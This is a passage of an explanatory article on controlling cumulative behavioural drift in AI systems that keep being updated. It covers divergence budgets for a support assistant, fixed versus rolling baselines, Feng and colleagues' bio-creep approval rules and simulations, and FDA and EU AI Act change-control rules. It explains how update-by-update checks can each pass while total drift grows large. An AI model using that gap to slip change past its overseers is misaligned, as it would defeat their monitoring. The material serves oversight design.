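The bound grows so fast because it assumes every update does as much harm as its divergence allows, always in the same direction. If the assistant alternated between referral probabilities of 0.25 and 0.245, it would keep returning to its original behaviour while the bound continued to rise. To guarantee a total change of at most 0.1 over 50 updates in a one-step task, the operator would have to limit each update to 0.000008 nats. If there were only one update, the limit would be 0.02 nats.

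A single direct comparison with the original baseline gives a tighter limit. The divergence of 0.11 nats limits the change to 0.23, regardless of the updates in between. Ariq and Shahid therefore advise operators to track a cumulative budget as well as one for each update, and to compare the system periodically with a stable reference. Their gate, CABA, compares a candidate only with the version it would replace, so on its own it would accept all 50 updates.

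### Why a baseline cannot stay fixed forever

Suppose the company gives the assistant access to order records, so it can settle many late refund requests that used to need a human. The best referral probability is now 0.10, which is 0.09 nats from the baseline. A gate with a fixed baseline and a budget of 0.05 would keep the assistant from going below about 0.13, so about three in every hundred of these customers would wait for a human unnecessarily. If the operator used only a monitor and let the assistant reach 0.10, the alarm would stay on and could no longer signal further drift.

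The stored situations also go out of date. If the company extends its refund deadline, the baseline's answer to the stored refund request may become wrong. Ariq and Shahid recommend refreshing the anchors whenever sensors, prompts, tools or the underlying model change.

An old baseline is also worse to return to. After a year, the support assistant's baseline would have no information about products launched since its approval and might not work with the company's current software.

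A reference that moves with each update avoids these problems but misses gradual drift. The table compares both kinds of reference using a budget of 0.05 nats and a baseline referral probability of 0.25.

| Change in referral probability | Divergence from previous version | Divergence from baseline | Which comparison raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.09 over 50 updates | at most 0.00007 | 0.108 | Baseline |
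| 0.14 to 0.40 in one update | 0.163 | 0.0499 | Previous version |
| 0.25 to 0.05 in one update | 0.225 | 0.225 | Both |

In the second row, the assistant had gradually moved to 0.14, within the budget, before one update nearly tripled its referrals to 0.40. Comparing against the fixed baseline doesn't catch this jump because 0.14 and 0.40 are on opposite sides of the 0.25 baseline, and each is within the permitted distance of it.

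Using both references also helps an operator find the cause of an alarm. An alarm from the comparison with the previous version points to the latest update, but if only the comparison with the baseline raises an alarm, the operator needs to review everything that has changed since approval. Lonkar's adoption rule, described at the start, also uses both the version in service and a fixed reference.

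### Bio-creep

Drug researchers call this kind of accumulation bio-creep. It can happen across a series of non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by no more than a set margin. If each trial uses the latest drug to pass as its reference, a series of slightly worse drugs can end with one that is much worse than the first.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same risk in medical software. The FDA had just proposed letting manufacturers update approved software under a protocol agreed in advance. Feng and colleagues argue that bio-creep is a greater risk for software than for drugs because manufacturers can change software quickly and easily.

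They judge a diagnostic program by its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update is acceptable if it is better on at least one measure and no more than a set margin worse on the other, which is 5 percentage points in the simulations.

Requiring each update to bring an improvement does not prevent bio-creep. Suppose one update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next raises sensitivity by 1.25 and lowers specificity by 2.5. Each is acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points.

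Feng and colleagues first consider two simple approval rules. Reset compares each candidate with the latest approved version, and Baseline compares it with the original. They then propose a rule called BAC, which compares a candidate with every version approved so far:

1. Collect new patient data after the manufacturer has proposed the candidate.
2. Test whether the candidate is acceptable compared with the oldest approved version.
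3. If it passes, test it against the next oldest, and continue up to the current version. Stop at the first failure.
4. Approve the candidate only if it passes every test.

Because the tests run in a fixed order and stop at a failure, the extra comparisons do not require a stricter significance level. But each new candidate uses up part of an error allowance, since testing many candidates raises the chance of approving a bad one by luck. The rule restores that part once the tests fall outside a recent window (15 periods in the simulations). In a stable population, this keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any window to at most 0.2. If the rule never restored the allowance, it would eventually have too little left to approve anything.

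A second proposed rule, BABR, makes it easier for a manufacturer whose product keeps improving to get updates approved. It uses the same comparisons but increases the error allowance each time an approved version becomes a new benchmark, which requires it to be better than the previous benchmark on at least one measure and no worse on the other. If every approval increased the allowance, a manufacturer could build it up by switching back and forth between two similar versions.

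### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times. The table gives sensitivity for three of the simulations, and specificity followed the same pattern. The first two result columns give the value at the end of the run, and the last gives the average over the run.

| Approval rule | Candidates slowly get worse | Candidates improve, then alternately worsen and improve | Model retrains on a growing data set |
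|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

When candidates slowly got worse, the Reset rule lost about 7 points on both measures over only about nine approved updates, more than the 5-point margin allowed in any single comparison. The other rules lost about 1 point.

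In the second simulation, the Baseline rule did worst of the four rules that allowed updates. The original version was weak, so once the software had improved, a candidate could be much worse than the current version and still beat the original. Baseline approved an average of 43 versions, compared with about three for BAC and BABR.

Limiting how far a system may move from an old baseline can therefore block improvement. If the operator instead sets a minimum performance based on that baseline, the system can lose improvements it has already made. BAC avoids this loss by raising its standard with each better version while keeping the older references.

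The stricter rules delayed some useful updates. In the last column, approving every candidate would have given an average sensitivity of 92.2%, although every rule that allowed updates ended at about 95% or 96%. In another simulation, with large improvements at every step, average sensitivity was 75.3% for BAC and 77.1% for Reset. The paper reports that the final versions under BABR and Reset differed by 4% on average in that simulation, but its results table lists a final sensitivity of 80.2% for both.

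BAC did badly when the relative merits of the versions changed over time. Its average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating, because it approved candidates that were better only at certain times. The gap was 14 points at the end of the run, probably in part because the run stopped when the cycle favoured the original version. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before using either of their rules. This seriously limits the rules' use in learning systems, which are often updated because the world is changing.

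*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the earlier guarantees hold only if the data distribution stays the same, and studies approval rules that control the error rate when it shifts. It also allows for manufacturers who change how they generate updates in response to past results.

### When to replace the baseline

Feng and colleagues conclude that their rules cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that human experts do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years and an automatic rule handle updates in between. Such a review would be a natural time to replace the support assistant's baseline.

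An operator should not replace the baseline automatically when the budget runs out, because this would repeat bio-creep with larger steps. If the monitor adopted the current version as its new baseline each time the divergence reached 0.05 nats, the assistant's referral probability could fall from 0.25 to 0.13 before the first replacement, to 0.05 before the second and to 0.008 before the third.

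Replacing the baseline is justified when people have examined the accumulated change and can explain why the new behaviour is better. In the order-records example, they would need to find that the assistant refers fewer requests because the records settle them. If it also refers fewer disputes that the records cannot settle, they should repair the assistant before approving it.

The proposed baseline should pass the full approval tests on fresh cases. The operator should also compare its results with those of every earlier baseline, as BAC does. Its KL divergence from the first baseline may be large, but it should keep every protected ability, such as refusing requests for another customer's address.

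If the anchors need replacing too, the operator should run both the old and the new baseline on both sets of anchors before retiring the old set. Otherwise, a decline that only the old anchors would reveal could go unnoticed. The operator should also keep the old baseline, its anchors and its test results for later comparisons.

The review should also happen before its scheduled date if a new tool or company rule changes the correct behaviour. Two years between reviews would be far too long for a system that updates several times a day.

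### The FDA's change control plans

For a medical device, the manufacturer cannot decide alone when a changed version counts as approved. The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans, which the agency issued in December 2024 and reissued on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review, sets out how a manufacturer can obtain approval for planned changes in advance. The 2024 text, reprinted by Innolitics, divides a plan into three parts:

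- The *Description of Modifications* lists the specific changes that the manufacturer plans to make.
- The *Modification Protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will develop, validate and install the changes in a way that "ensures the continued safety and effectiveness of the device across the intended use populations".
- The *Impact Assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

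The protocol in the FDA's guidance has four components: data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The FDA Group's *Guidance Breakdown*, a consultancy's summary, adds that manufacturers need a statistical analysis plan, tests on difficult cases, and performance checks across patient groups and conditions of use.

The 2023 draft of the guidance also asked manufacturers to discuss how one modification affects another and "the collective impact of implementing all modifications" (quoted in Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update*, 2023). *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) reports that the final version made few changes to the required components of a plan. The FDA Group says that the impact assessment must cover cumulative effects and compare modified versions with the original device, so the original is a fixed reference.

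How well a plan prevents bio-creep depends on its tests. If the protocol only requires each version to come within 1 point of the previous version's sensitivity, ten updates could lower sensitivity by 10 points. A manufacturer can prevent this by also requiring that sensitivity never fall more than, say, 2 points below that of the originally authorised device.

The FDA describes the guidance as recommendations. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the guidance also explains when a modification requires a new submission despite an approved plan.

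### Continuing change under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies a similar principle to high-risk systems, such as those that evaluate job candidates. Under Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, these systems "shall undergo a new conformity assessment procedure in the event of a substantial modification". A conformity assessment checks whether a system meets the Act's requirements. The obligation applies even if the modified system stays with its current user.

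The same article contains the exemption for systems that continue to learn. It covers changes to the system and its performance that were "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" and described in the provider's technical documentation. Recital 128 describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". By contrast, a system counts as new if its intended purpose changes or if a change, such as a new software architecture, may affect its compliance.

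Article 43(4) does not specify how to add up small changes. Because it covers changes in performance as well as in the algorithm, a provider could set a range of permitted performance, measured against the version that passed the assessment. Updates that together moved performance outside this range would then no longer count as a predetermined change. If the provider documents only that the system will retrain on new data, it is much harder to tell when learning has gone beyond what the assessment covered. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) examines how the test for substantial modification applies to cases including a hiring system and a medical device used together with other AI systems.

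The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, originally due to start on 2 August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to publish guidance on plans for monitoring systems after sale, with a voluntary template |
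| 2 December 2027 | The duties apply to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | The duties apply to high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for providers and deployers of existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply |

The amendment moves machinery to a separate regime. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, and these are to apply by 2 August 2028.

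Systems on the market before the duties begin must meet them only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". The European Union explains in recital 39 that once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling units of the same type and model "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged".

Neither the article nor the recital says whether continued learning changes a system's design. A hiring system sold in November 2027 could be making very different decisions two years later, after hundreds of small updates, even though its provider never redesigned it. A provider relying on this exemption should therefore store the version in service on the date the duties begin and compare later versions with it, so that it has a record of the total change if a regulator asks.
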